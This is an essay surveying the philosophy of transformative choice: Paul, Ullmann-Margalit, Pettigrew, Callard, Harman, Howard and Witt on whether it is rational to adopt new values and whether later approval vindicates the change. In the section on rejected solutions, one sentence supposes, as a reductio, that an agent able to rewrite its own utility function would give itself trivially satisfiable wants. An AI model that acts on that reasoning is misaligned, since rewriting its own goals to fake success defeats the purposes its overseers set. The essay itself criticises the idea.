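# Choosing to change one's own values: self-modification, later endorsement and the ability to reconsider

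## What is different about a choice that changes the chooser's own values?

Most decisions leave the decider's values alone. Someone who picks a mortgage or a holiday wants much the same things afterwards, and can judge the choice by those wants. Some decisions change the wants themselves. Having a first child can do this, as can religious conversion, psychedelic drugs, brain surgery, electrical stimulation through implanted electrodes, enhancing intelligence, and redesigning a mind's capacity for pleasure and suffering. In the future, directly editing a mind that runs as software could do it too. After such a change, a person may disagree with their earlier self about what makes a life good.

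The best-known example in philosophy comes from L. A. Paul (2014). *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book on transformative experience, asks the reader to imagine a single chance to become a vampire. The bite is quick and painless, and the change is permanent. Vampires have new senses, great strength and speed, and look good in any outfit, but they must avoid sunlight and drink blood, which comes from cows and chickens. All of the reader's friends, who have similar interests and views, have already become vampires and are delighted. They say that they have a sense of purpose they lacked as humans and would not go back if they could, but that they can't really explain any of this to a human.

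Advice from friends who share one's tastes is usually good evidence when choosing a film or a restaurant. But these friends shared the reader's tastes before the bite, and they are giving their advice after it, with a vampire's preferences. In *Vampires and life decisions*, a short version of the case on Oxford University Press's blog, Paul points out that the person who declines can't know what she is missing. So if she wants to choose by what each life would be like, she has no better grounds for refusing than for accepting.

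### Preferences, values and endorsement

Someone who prefers tea to coffee wants tea more. Many preferences depend on others. A commuter may prefer the early train only because it gets her to work on time, and she would lose that preference if a new timetable meant it no longer did. People want other things for their own sake, as when a parent wants her children to flourish. These wants are a person's values, and a value change is a lasting change in them. Hawkins (2019), in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, reserves the word "radical" for changes in which several core values shift, or in which some deeper feature of a person's psychology shifts and typically brings new values with it.

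People also have preferences about their own preferences, called second-order preferences. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't has one. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gives another example in a footnote to *Big Decisions* (2006). A man hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them, and he did not want to become like them. He eventually had a child, became boring, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before he had the child and New Person afterwards. Old Person preferred not to have New Person's preferences, but New Person approved of having them.

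Endorsement is the changed person's approval of the change. It differs from contentment, since someone can enjoy her present life and still regret having become the sort of person who enjoys it. The vampires are content and also endorse having become vampires, which makes them persuasive.

### Learning what something is like, and coming to care about different things

Paul's term "transformative experience" combines two things that can occur separately. One is learning what an experience is like when no description could have taught it, which Paul calls an epistemic transformation. *The Transformative Experience*, a recorded talk (Paul, 2014), illustrates this with durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people call the king of fruits and others compare to ice cream eaten beside a sewer. A traveller choosing between durian and pineapple for breakfast can't choose by taste if she has never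 eaten durian. One mouthful teaches her what it tastes like, and the rest of her life goes on as before. Paul draws the same lesson from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who grows up in a black-and-white room with every book on colour science and still learns something when she first sees a red fire engine.

A person can also come to care about different things without any such discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells Derek Parfit's case of a young Russian aristocrat and socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He foresees that he may lose his ideals once he has the money, and he tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Given his background, he presumably already knows what wealth is like, but he expects to lose his reason for disapproving of it. Paul calls this kind of change in core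 preferences a personal transformation.

Under the strict definition in Paul's (2019) *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, an experience is transformative only if it changes both what a person knows and what she cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child. Nobody can know what attachment to a particular child is like before that child exists, and parents often find that they want different things from life. She also describes a man deaf from birth, at home in the Deaf community, who is considering a cochlear implant. He does not know what hearing is like, and hearing might change much of how he lives. Paul proposes that the change in knowledge leads to the change in values. Once someone knows what an experience is like, she can accurately imagine situations that involve it and discover things about it that she could not have known before, and those discoveries change her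 preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows a looser connection, in which the two changes simply occur together.

Critics have mostly attacked Paul's claim about knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Harman's argument that anyone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood, which Krishnamurthy extends to babysitting and even raising a cat. Paul replies that people with enough experience of that sort may already have been transformed. The critics' point is fair for parenthood but weaker for gaining a new sense. Even if they are right in every case, better imagination would remove only the ignorance, not the conflict of values. A human with a perfect preview of vampire life would know how blood tastes to a vampire and how much vampires enjoy it, but she would still have to decide how much that enjoyment should count now,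 while the idea disgusts her.

### Ullmann-Margalit's big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit described that conflict some thirty years before Paul's book. Her 1984/85 essay *Opting*, which she later reworked as *Big Decisions*, compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. A very small decision is choosing from a bowl of identical sweets, where there is no reason to take one rather than another. She calls very large decisions "opting", and her examples include Edward VIII giving up the throne, the early Zionist pioneers leaving everything behind for Palestine, and a gifted young person torn between the concert piano and mathematics.

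Opting has four features. It is core-affecting, which means it is likely to change the person's beliefs and desires abruptly and fundamentally. It is irrevocable, because going back would be impossible or ruinous. The person knows both of these things when she chooses. The rejected option also keeps what Ullmann-Margalit calls a shadow presence, in that years later the person may still measure her life against it. If she has no sense of a real choice, for example because she feels that no other path is open, she is converting. If she knows that she is making decisions but never notices that any of them is big, she is drifting.

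A choice that changes the chooser's values is a problem for decision theory even when she does everything right. She collects the evidence, thinks it over, and takes the option that best satisfies her desires given her beliefs. The choice then changes those desires and beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit says that the chooser has exchanged one "rationality base" for another, meaning the set of beliefs and desires by which anyone would judge whether her actions make sense. She had to use her old beliefs and desires to make a choice that she will live with after they have changed.

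Decision theorists do have methods for agents who change. Richard Jeffrey worked out how a person's degrees of belief should shift after a new observation, but his method derives the new beliefs from the old ones plus the observation, so the old structure survives. Ullmann-Margalit thinks opting disturbs too much at once for such a calculation, and she compares it to the sudden switch in how we see an ambiguous drawing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that decision theory is hard to apply to choices such as becoming a monk, changing nationality or getting divorced, because nobody can hold the chooser's preferences and values constant.

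Ullmann-Margalit requires the choice to be irrevocable, but the same problem can arise when it is reversible. An emigrant can return home, for example, but research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi, which Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes, suggests that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. When they later decide whether to return, they may no longer want what they wanted when they left. Ullmann-Margalit herself says that after a change in a person's core, the idea of going back on the decision may lose its meaning.

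As a practical remedy, she suggests splitting the decision into small, reversible steps. A woman unsure about marrying a man can live with him first. An academic with an offer from an unfamiliar country can teach there for a term, then bring the family for a year. The advice is sensible, though her account of drifting suggests a limit to it. After a year together, the couple judge marriage with whatever tastes they have developed during that year, so they may no longer want to reverse a step even if doing so would be easy.

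### A new ability, a new belief, a new aim

People change their minds constantly, and most of those changes leave their values untouched. Decision theory has a compact way to separate the kinds. In a standard version, a person scores each act *a* by its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* stands for a way the world might be, *p* is the probability the person gives to each *s*, and *u* is her utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically by her preferences. A new ability adds an act to the list she chooses from, and a new belief about how to achieve her aims changes *p*. If *u* ranks outcomes by how much she wants them for their own sake, a new final aim changes *u*, and only this counts as a change in her values.

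Suppose a saleswoman has no interest in wine. To use invented numbers, landing a certain client is worth 20 to her and a quiet evening at home is worth 3. She thinks going to a wine tasting would raise her chance of landing the client by 10 percentage points, which makes it worth 2, so she stays at home. Then a colleague mentions that the client collects Burgundy. She raises her estimate to 20 points, which makes the tasting worth 4, so she goes. Only her belief about means has changed. After some months of tastings, she has a new ability: she can tell grapes apart by smell and talk about vintages over dinner. Two years later, she goes to tastings even when no client will be there, because she now values the tasting itself at 5.

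That last change gave her a new final aim, which she never decided to acquire. The belief led her to start going to tastings, and the ability let her notice differences she couldn't detect before. It would be hard to tell from the number of evenings she went out when the wine stopped being a means. A better test is whether she would keep going to tastings if she lost the job. If she would, she wants the wine for its own sake. Agnes Callard, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, also writes about someone learning to appreciate wine. Unlike the saleswoman, Callard's learner sets out to acquire the new value, with only a dim idea of what it is.

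### Two judges and no third

Few people worry much about acquiring a taste for wine, but when a choice would change someone's values deeply, it is hard to say who should assess the change.

People who choose to change their values cannot yet judge the choice from the standpoint of their new values. This is partly because they don't know what the change will be like, but Paul describes a case in which more information would not help. A woman has no children, loves her life and thinks of herself as child-free. Suppose all the research shows, and every parent she knows tells her, that she would come to rate parenthood far above her current life. Even if she accepts this forecast as reliable, she doesn't yet have the preferences that would make parenthood satisfying. If she acts on it, she overrules what she cares about now in favour of what she would care about afterwards.

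The new self approves of the change because of the change itself. The bite that turns someone into a vampire gives them both a taste for the night and approval of that taste. In the précis, Paul wonders whether Dracula's kiss twists its victims' desires. If the bite would produce delight whether or not the new life was better, the delight is no evidence either way, and asking more vampires won't help, since they have all been bitten too. Later writers call this kind of change self-validating. A self-validating change doesn't prove the vampires wrong, since someone who has learned to love music is also glad of it because of the learning, and few people would call them deluded.

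There is also no neutral third self to ask. Anyone who ranks sunlight against endless nights must use some set of preferences to do it. Second-order preferences don't help, because Old Person's and New Person's were opposed. Ullmann-Margalit writes of that case, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the values of past, present and future selves together, but somebody still has to set the weights. A person who believes that some lives are better than others whatever anyone wants does have a third standard in principle, but she will have to interpret it with either a human's sense of what is good or a vampire's.

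This last step has less force when the change is narrow. The saleswoman wants to pay the rent both before and after her two years of tastings, and at either time she could see that filling a cellar with Bordeaux would be a mistake. A person can judge a change by the values that survive it, as long as those values bear on the question and the change has not affected them too.

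## Can it be rational to choose different values for oneself?

Paul thinks that someone facing a transformative choice can't calculate expected utility in the ordinary way. To do so, she has to know how much she would value each outcome, which often depends on what living through it would be like. In a transformative case, she can find that out only by going ahead. She therefore lacks a utility she needs to compare her options, and if choosing rationally means comparing them, she can't choose rationally. Even if she knew that utility, she would still have two utility functions, one from before the change and one from after it.

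In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) points out that the argument about the blank rests on a particular view of decision theory. Paul assumes that utilities are real strengths of desire and that a rational person consults them as she deliberates. Some theorists treat utilities as only a summary of what a person would choose, so she has nothing to consult. Others ask only that she pick the option with the highest expected utility, whether or not she can tell which one it is. Neither view helps someone who is still deciding, which is the situation that interests Paul.

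### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own remedy keeps expected utility but changes what the chooser assigns a value to. A traveller who has never eaten durian can't assign a value to its taste, but she can value finding out what it tastes like, because she knows how much she enjoys new experiences. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, applies the same idea to becoming a vampire or a parent. A woman who rationally chooses parenthood does so because she wants to discover who she will become, and if she declines, it is because she prefers to remain who she is. She may accept that she would be happier as a parent and still decline, so her refusal need not come from a failure to see what is good for her.

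Pettigrew isn't persuaded. Discovering the taste of durian and eating it are the same event, so describing the choice differently doesn't change its outcomes. The only change is that the traveller now counts novelty and ignores everything else she cares about. Pettigrew sees no better reason to count only novelty than to count only beauty or only moral value. If the taste is the one thing she can't know, she could leave it out and still count everything else.

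According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agnes Callard also objects that a wish to discover things gives no way of ranking one discovery above another, so it won't help someone choose between a monastery and a marriage. Curiosity also seems a poor reason for having a child, who will have to live with the result. Paul could answer that this last objection is a moral one, and that it counts just as much against having a child for one's own happiness.

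### Evidence from people who have already changed

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa think the chooser can assign a value to an experience without knowing what it is like. In their example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience, though none of them can describe it. A person who knows this has an excellent reason to look.

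Real testimony is more mixed, but decision theorists have a standard way to handle uncertainty, and Pettigrew applies it to the chooser's own utilities. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 per cent value it at 3, and 30 per cent value it at −12. If a prospective parent has no reason to think herself unusual, she can use those percentages as her probabilities:

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

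If her life without children is worth 0 on the same scale, she should stay childless. The philosopher Sarah Moss doubts that people can often rule out being unusual. For example, half of all mothers might call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural might. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know which figure applies to her. With parenthood, she may not even know which of her traits matter.

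Paul's main reply is that someone who chooses in this way gives up choosing authentically. She imagines telling a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if he gains sight. He learns something true about his future tastes but still has no idea what green looks like. In her earlier book, which Pettigrew quotes, Paul warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality" in which people no longer decide from their own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the prospective parent uses the statistics as evidence about her own utilities, unlike someone who adopts society's verdict on a moral question because he lacks the courage to reach his own. That seems right as far as it goes, since a patient who picks a painkiller because it worked for other people is still acting on her own wish to be out of pain.

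Other critics think imagination can do more. Amy Kind argues that a person who can imagine an evening's babysitting can gradually work up to imagining parenthood, if she is good enough at imagining. Nomy Arpaly agrees that the obstacle is poor imagination. Most people have never noticed that a giraffe's coffee would be cold by the time it reached its stomach, but they could have worked it out. Paul's authenticity reply doesn't apply to this proposal, since a person who imagines her future is using her own point of view. Paul instead doubts that the proposal works. In reply to a similar suggestion from Jenann Ismael, Paul invites anyone who disagrees to tell a Vietnam veteran that they know what the war was like because they have seen a graphic film about it.

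Paul's better argument against relying on testimony is that the vampires' delight came from the bite. She adds a starker case, in which everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems content afterwards and experts predict that the reader would be too. Hardly anyone would take that as a good reason to have one. The patient who takes the painkiller wants relief both before and after, but nobody considering a lobotomy already wants what the lobotomised person will be content with.

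### Three solutions that Pettigrew rejects

Pettigrew's book is mostly about that conflict. One of his recurring characters, Aneri, has been offered jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. She now values conformity a little more than self-direction. Conservation would suit her well, and she would find police work frustrating. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace, so if she joined the police she would come to value conformity much more. Police work would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

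Some economists and philosophers would say that Aneri's values never really change. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, illustrates their view with someone who prefers rollercoasters to steam trains at twenty and the reverse at ninety. She wants physical pleasure at both ages, and only her body has changed. If every case were like this, a person could add up, for each life she might lead, how well each moment would satisfy what she wanted at the time, and choose the life with the highest total.

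But Aneri has no obvious equivalent of physical pleasure, unless it is getting whatever she approves of at the time. The total can also be misleading. Pettigrew describes a woman who badly wants to have written a novel, doesn't much enjoy writing, and expects to stop caring about having written one once it is finished. She would never have what she wanted while she wanted it, but starting the book still seems reasonable. Pettigrew also thinks the rule makes changing one's values too easy. Aneri would have to join the police for a slightly better fit, however much she now disliked the person she would become. By the same rule, an agent that could rewrite its own utility function should give itself wants that are trivial to satisfy.

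Another solution is to ask which preferences she would prefer to have (her higher-order preferences), and to give each possible set of preferences a utility. Pettigrew thinks this helps in the case of Giang, a very serious man who can't see the point of joking but would like to value frivolity a little more. If Giang spends time with a friend who has the balance right, his tastes will probably shift towards hers. But for many people the higher-order preferences change along with the others, as they did for Ullmann-Margalit's man who became a boring and happy father.

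Pettigrew also asks why higher-order preferences should take priority. Someone who watches reality television and wishes he preferred Handel can try to acquire that taste, or he can decide that he is being a snob and drop the wish. Either would make his preferences consistent.

Someone who believes in objective value can treat the problem as one about evidence. On this view, there is one true utility function, and a person's own utilities are her best estimate of it. Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is 20 and thinking of joining the army. She gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that an army career is truly worth 9 and that it is truly worth 1, so she values it at 5. By 30 she will be 90 per cent confident of one or the other, and will value the career at either 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these equally likely, and their average is 5, so her present estimate already takes her future opinions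 into account.

This works only if Effie's later self has learned something. A person who has just eaten psychedelic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in outer space, but he shouldn't start believing it now. Someone who believes in objective value therefore has to decide whether a change of values is more like learning or taking the mushrooms. Pettigrew's main objection is that this view requires too many objective facts. Most people accept that the end of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but a single utility function would also require a fact about whether a life among books is better than a life in nature, and exactly how much better. Pettigrew finds that extremely implausible. A more modest objectivist could say that some lives are better than others and leave many comparisons open, but the comparison between Aneri's two careers might well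 be one of those.

### A weighted average of one's selves

Pettigrew's own answer is that Aneri should decide as if on behalf of a group made up of her past, present and future selves. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), where he summarises the theory, he describes himself as a "corporate entity" whose current self has temporary charge of the decisions. For each way her life might go, Aneri takes the utility that each self in that life would give it, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds up the results:

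*U*(*a*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*a*)

Here *a* is an option with a known outcome, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the utility functions of the selves, and the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ add up to 1. If she isn't sure how things will turn out, she averages over the possibilities using her present beliefs. She doesn't need to pool beliefs in the same way because, Pettigrew argues, all the selves want true beliefs, so none can complain if she uses her best estimate of the truth. But they don't all want the same life, and a self whose wishes she ignored would have a complaint.

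He doesn't say exactly what the weights should be. Future selves get some weight because they will live with the decision. Past selves may get some too, if they made sacrifices that put the present self in her current position. The present self may get a bit more weight than the others.

Some invented numbers show what the weights do. To keep things simple, leave out Aneri's past selves. If she goes into conservation her values stay the same, and the job scores 8 for her present self and 8 for her later self. Joining the police scores 2 for her present self and 10 for the officer she would become. With weight *w* on her present self and 1 − *w* on the later one, conservation scores 8 whatever *w* is. The police job scores

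2*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 8*w*

This is more than 8 only if *w* is below 0.25, so she should join only if she gives the officer more than three times as much weight as she gives herself now. With equal weights, joining scores 6 and she stays as she is. If *w* is 1, her future approval has no weight, and she can change her values only if the change serves the ones she has now.

Now multiply all the officer's scores by 0.7. Her 10 becomes 7, and joining scores

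2*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 5*w*

This is never more than 7, so joining scores lower than conservation at every possible weight. The later self's score of 8 for conservation doesn't change, because Aneri never becomes the officer if conservation is chosen.

Nothing about the officer has changed, though. Decision theorists measure a person's utilities by asking which gambles she would accept. They assign any two numbers to her worst and best outcomes. To score an outcome in between, they offer her a gamble between the best and the worst, and find the chance of the best at which she would be indifferent between the gamble and having that outcome for certain. If the chance is 60 per cent, the outcome scores 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 7. The two scales describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. The starting point of the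 scale is arbitrary too. Adding 5 to all the officer's original scores doesn't change her preferences, but Aneri should then join whenever *w* is below about 0.54.

So before Aneri can use the rule, she needs to measure both selves' values on one scale. She could set everybody's worst outcome at 0 and everybody's best at 1. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures for the people he loves. Each new worst outcome becomes the 0 and other outcomes move up the scale, so lemon ice cream becomes more valuable to Michael just because he has imagined something worse. The economist John Harsanyi suggested imagining what it would be like to be each person in each situation, and ranking the results. That requires the kind of insight into a future self that Paul thinks people lack.

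Pettigrew prefers to compare differences in value. Aneri might judge that the value she gives an outcome will rise by the same amount as the gap between two outcomes she can already compare, such as a day with chocolate ice cream and the same day with vanilla. Two suitable judgements of this kind would fix the whole scale. This is less demanding than Harsanyi's method, but it would be much easier after the change than before it. She can ask serving police officers, but they will be comparing their present values with values they only remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as a sign that such comparisons are difficult. In the invented example, the change of scale alters the answer as much as any choice of weights would, so Aneri can't leave the scale to be settled later.

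### Whether the future self is a stranger

Paul objects to the whole approach, even with a common scale, because it has Aneri weigh the police officer's wishes as a committee weighs its members' wishes, when she is supposed to be deciding about her own life. Paul thinks a person's future self should be an integrated part of her, and that the problem of transformative choice arises because she can't see how it could be.

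Pettigrew's theory does better with people who already see their future selves as different people. Parfit's young Russian, for example, asked his wife to think of him as dead if wealth made him lose his socialist ideals. If the man he would become really is someone else, the young man has no self-interested reason to satisfy that man's wishes. The philosopher Rebecca Chan makes a similar point about Pascal's Wager, the argument that infinite happiness makes it worth trying to believe in God. If faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else, that other person would get the happiness.

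Pettigrew can reply that the Russian still owes the heir something, as he does other people, and that a small weight might be enough. But setting the weights then requires deciding how far a person may sacrifice someone he will become, which is an ethical question that can't be settled with the formula.

The Russian saw his ideals as the part of himself he couldn't lose, and many people seem to think the same way. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found in 2014 that people treat moral traits as the most central to who someone is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later work by Molouki, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels supported this and found that people regard a change as more drastic when it is undesired or for the worse. The proposed explanation is that people expect to improve with age, so they don't recognise themselves in a future where they get worse.

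These findings are about what people believe, so they can't prove that the heir would be a different person. The second set gives the Russian some reason to be careful, because if people are quicker to disown a future self whose values they dislike, "that wouldn't be me" may partly mean "I disapprove of him". He can't then use it as a separate reason for ignoring the heir's wishes. Chan avoids part of the difficulty by allowing that the same human being survives while the self that matters for self-interest does not. The Russian could accept that the heir will have his body and memories and still see no reason to save money for him.

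### Working towards a value

In the work discussed so far, a person chooses between two selves that are already complete. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, thinks this leaves out the most common way people deliberately take on new values, which she calls aspiration. Someone who is trying to become a music lover doesn't yet value music as a music lover does, but she suspects there is something in it, keeps going to concerts even when they bore her, and wants to appreciate music more than she does. Her reasons have two sides. One depends on what she already cares about, which may just be following her friends' conversation. She will fully understand the other only when she has acquired the new value.

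Callard sets out a dilemma about creating new values for oneself. If the new value follows from values a person already has, she is only working out what she was committed to all along. This is true of someone who values health and joins a gym hoping to acquire a taste for exercise. If the new value has no rational connection with her old ones, it may be new, but she didn't create it.

She also can't acquire the new value simply by approving of it. Suppose she doesn't care about a political campaign but concludes that, as a feminist, she ought to. Callard argues that she has then changed her mind about what she ought to value, but still doesn't care about the campaign.

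Callard avoids the problem by giving authority to the later self. In the other accounts, the earlier self sets the standard and shapes the later one to meet it. Callard's aspirant instead looks up to the person she is trying to become, and judges her early efforts by that person's standards as she gradually comes to understand them. This doesn't require the future to cause the past. The music student's present desires cause her to buy the ticket, but she will be better able to judge whether she listened well in ten years' time.

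Callard's account helps with ignorance, since an aspirant can act reasonably before she knows exactly what she is after. It helps less with the conflict of values. A recruit could aspire to be a good torturer, get better at it, and come to see his early squeamishness as a beginner's mistake. His later self can judge his progress, but that doesn't make it right to have started. The account explains how a change of values can be a person's own achievement, but we need another reason to think the achievement is worth having.

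A sudden technical change in someone's values might be rational without being aspiration. Suppose a woman reads an article about opera and takes a pill that makes her love it by the next morning. Callard says that an aspirant doesn't acquire a value as she might acquire an ulcer or an inheritance. Although this woman chose to take the pill, she acquired her love of opera much as she might acquire an inheritance, so she wasn't aspiring. She never tried to hear what opera lovers hear, and never had the chance to find out along the way that she had misunderstood them. Taking the pill might still have been rational if she already wanted to enjoy evenings at the opera with her husband, because it was a quick way to get what she wanted, like a drug that made the gym enjoyable.

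The answer is different if the technology only helps. Callard allows that parents, teachers and lovers can greatly influence someone's values, provided that they assist her efforts and don't replace them. A treatment could do the same. Suppose a man has spent years trying to become patient with his children, apologising, starting again and slowly learning what patience requires. If a drug calms his temper, he still has to notice when his daughter needs more time and give it to her. If it made him patient overnight with everybody, including a man who was cheating her, it would have replaced the learning he still had to do.

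## Does being glad afterwards show that the change was right?

The father whose drug calms his temper will probably be glad he took it, and so will the woman who takes the opera pill. If they can foresee this, it looks like a good reason to go ahead. People often reason this way. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes an evening when she couldn't decide whether to work on a paper or see a film. She concluded, sensibly it seems, that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she did.

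In another case, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, are deciding whether he should have a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech and grow up in the hearing world. They have deaf friends whose deafness has shaped their characters and friendships, and who don't wish that their own parents could have cured them as babies. Stevie's parents predict that without the implant he will become a happy deaf adult, and that they will love him as he is and be glad they refused. So they refuse. Harman thinks this reasoning is bad, although it has the same form as the reasoning about the paper.

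Another of Harman's examples involves a deliberate change of values. She considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't now mind what other people would call her laziness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tough, self-assured and respectful of authority, and make her value those traits, so she would be glad she had joined. Many people would accept this as a reason to enlist, but Harman doesn't.

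Harman uses "glad" to mean that someone prefers what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not they feel happy. She sets aside some easy cases. If a drug would make someone delighted with disastrous choices, or an expedition would convince an explorer of a discovery he hadn't made, their later gladness is obviously no evidence that the choice was right. The people in the deafness and army cases, by contrast, are not deluded.

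### Reflection for Desires

Harman suggests that people who reason this way rely on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it later, and that she won't by then know less or be a worse judge of what is valuable.

Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs, that you should take into account now what you expect to think later. Effie's estimate of an army career did this by allowing for what she expected to think at 30, when she would know more. Harman thinks the principle might work for beliefs because they always aim at the truth, which doesn't change in the meantime. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because people come to love different people.

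By the time Stevie is twenty, his parents love the person he has become, and wishing they had chosen the implant would mean wishing for a son with a different character. They might admit that his life would have gone better with the implant and still not wish for it, which Harman finds reasonable. But while he is a baby, deafness hasn't shaped his character, so they don't yet love the person it will make him and can't prefer deafness for that reason. They have to decide based on how his life is likely to go, and Harman thinks that favours the implant. So the parents can correctly predict a reasonable preference, formed without any loss of knowledge or judgement, and still be wrong to adopt it now. If that is right, Reflection for Desires is false.

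Many deaf people would reject Harman's view that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. But she has a less controversial example, a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, but she should still wait.

Harman applies the same diagnosis to the army example. The reservist's gladness would rest on an admiration for toughness that the civilian doesn't have. The civilian therefore can't treat that later gladness as a reason to join, though she may have other reasons.

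Philip Pettit suggested to Harman that she had refuted the principle only for preferences that come from love. She replies that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe it in the remaining cases. She also discusses a case from Derek Parfit that doesn't involve love. On Thursday, a patient would rather have a painful operation on Sunday than a more painful one on Saturday. When he wakes up on Sunday, he can't remember whether he has had the operation, and he hopes he had the more painful one on Saturday, because then it would be over. Harman thinks both preferences are reasonable.

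### Being glad either way

There seems to be a quicker way to dismiss the fourteen-year-old's reasoning. If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child and be glad she waited. Since she can predict that she will be glad either way, the same reasoning supports both having a baby now and waiting.

Harman agrees that this shows something has gone wrong, but she doesn't think it explains what. Even if the girl will be glad either way, having a baby now would not be reasonable, because her life would go so much better if she waited.

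A person also can't simply choose whatever would make her gladdest afterwards. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the baby, she will find it unbearable to think of the child not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. She would therefore be much gladder if she had the baby, even though that is the worse choice.

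Harman still thinks being glad is usually good evidence that a choice was right. For example, she will be glad she worked on the paper because working was the better choice. But gladness is not good evidence if it is unreasonable or based on misleading information, or if it comes from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Someone who has changed her values will often be unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have been.

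Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, thinks even this overstates what gladness shows. Suppose Harman's writer is choosing between working on the paper and seeing an old friend. She would be glad either way, because the paper would be further along or the conversation would have been a welcome break. Neither evening changes who she is, but her gladness still doesn't show which was better. In the original example, it seemed to show this only because we assumed that she would have regretted going to the film.

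Howard therefore proposes looking at a person's attitudes in all the relevant possible futures. If someone would reasonably be glad to have sung at a karaoke night and would reasonably regret having stayed in her seat, she has a good reason to sing. Stevie would reasonably be glad with or without the implant, so his future attitudes don't show which option is better. Howard doesn't share Harman's view that being deaf is worse. He says that Stevie's parents must decide on other grounds, and that they can't conclude from this that both options are equally good.

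Later approval often can't show whether a change of values was right, because the person might have approved of either choice. Pettigrew's Aneri would approve of joining the police if she joined, and of staying out if she stayed out. Regret is more useful evidence when it comes years later from people who declined a change, because the change can't have caused it. They may still overestimate how good the life they missed would have been.

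### When the treatment produces the approval

In Harman's examples, the approval develops over years of loving a child or living as a soldier. An intervention in the brain might produce it more directly. Howard discusses an example from John Rawls in which a psychiatrist uses shock therapy to make a patient give up a philosophical belief. The patient later sincerely approves of the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist says the treatment is permissible because she will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her.

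Howard thinks Rawls dismisses the patient's approval too quickly. All values have causes, including upbringing and friendship, and the patient may be able to defend hers with reasons that don't mention the treatment. Such a defence supports her approval if she would have recognised those reasons before the treatment. If the treatment also determined what she counts as a reason, her defence is just another effect of it.

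Witt makes a stronger objection in *Identity change and informed consent* (2017), a paper on medical treatments that alter personality. He considers a patient whose brain stimulation changed his central aims and also made him approve of the change. Witt argues that this approval isn't the patient's own, because it came from the stimulation rather than his deliberation, and he had no more control over it than over the change in his aims. It therefore can't replace informed consent. Witt also objects to the usual practice of warning patients about identity changes as if they were ordinary side effects. Unlike a headache, such a change may alter the values the patient used to weigh the risk.

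Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, argue that endorsing a value isn't enough to make it one's own, since people who had been successfully brainwashed would endorse their new values too. They are answering the philosopher Justin Caouette, who points out that people rarely choose their mental states. Someone who wakes up feeling edgy for no obvious reason can still decide what to do about it. Focquaert and Schermer agree when the change is small. But they argue that if the change is radical, the person considering it has changed too, and if she hasn't noticed the change, she can't consider it.

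One reply to Witt about brain enhancement uses an invented married couple, Kelly and Larry. Kelly is an art director who has a procedure to make her more creative, quicker-thinking and more cheerful. It works, but she also starts to see the world differently and to want things she hadn't expected. She likes her new self. Larry suspects she likes it only because the procedure made her like it.

But a few years earlier, Larry gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga, and started sleeping at least eight hours a night. After several months, he too was more creative, sharper and more cheerful. His personality had also changed in ways he hadn't foreseen, and he liked the result. All of this came from the effects of food, exercise and sleep on his brain, not from reasoning. Most people would still say his approval was his own, and if it was, it is hard to see why Kelly's isn't.

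Larry changed more slowly than Kelly, but he didn't notice his new personality until he already had it, so the slowness gave him no extra control. He also made more effort, but he put it into running and reasoned no more about his new personality than Kelly did about hers. He could perhaps change back by giving up running, but Kelly's procedure might be reversible too. Kelly agreed to it without knowing everything it would do, which counts against her original decision. But she now knows exactly how it changed her, so her present approval is better informed than her consent was.

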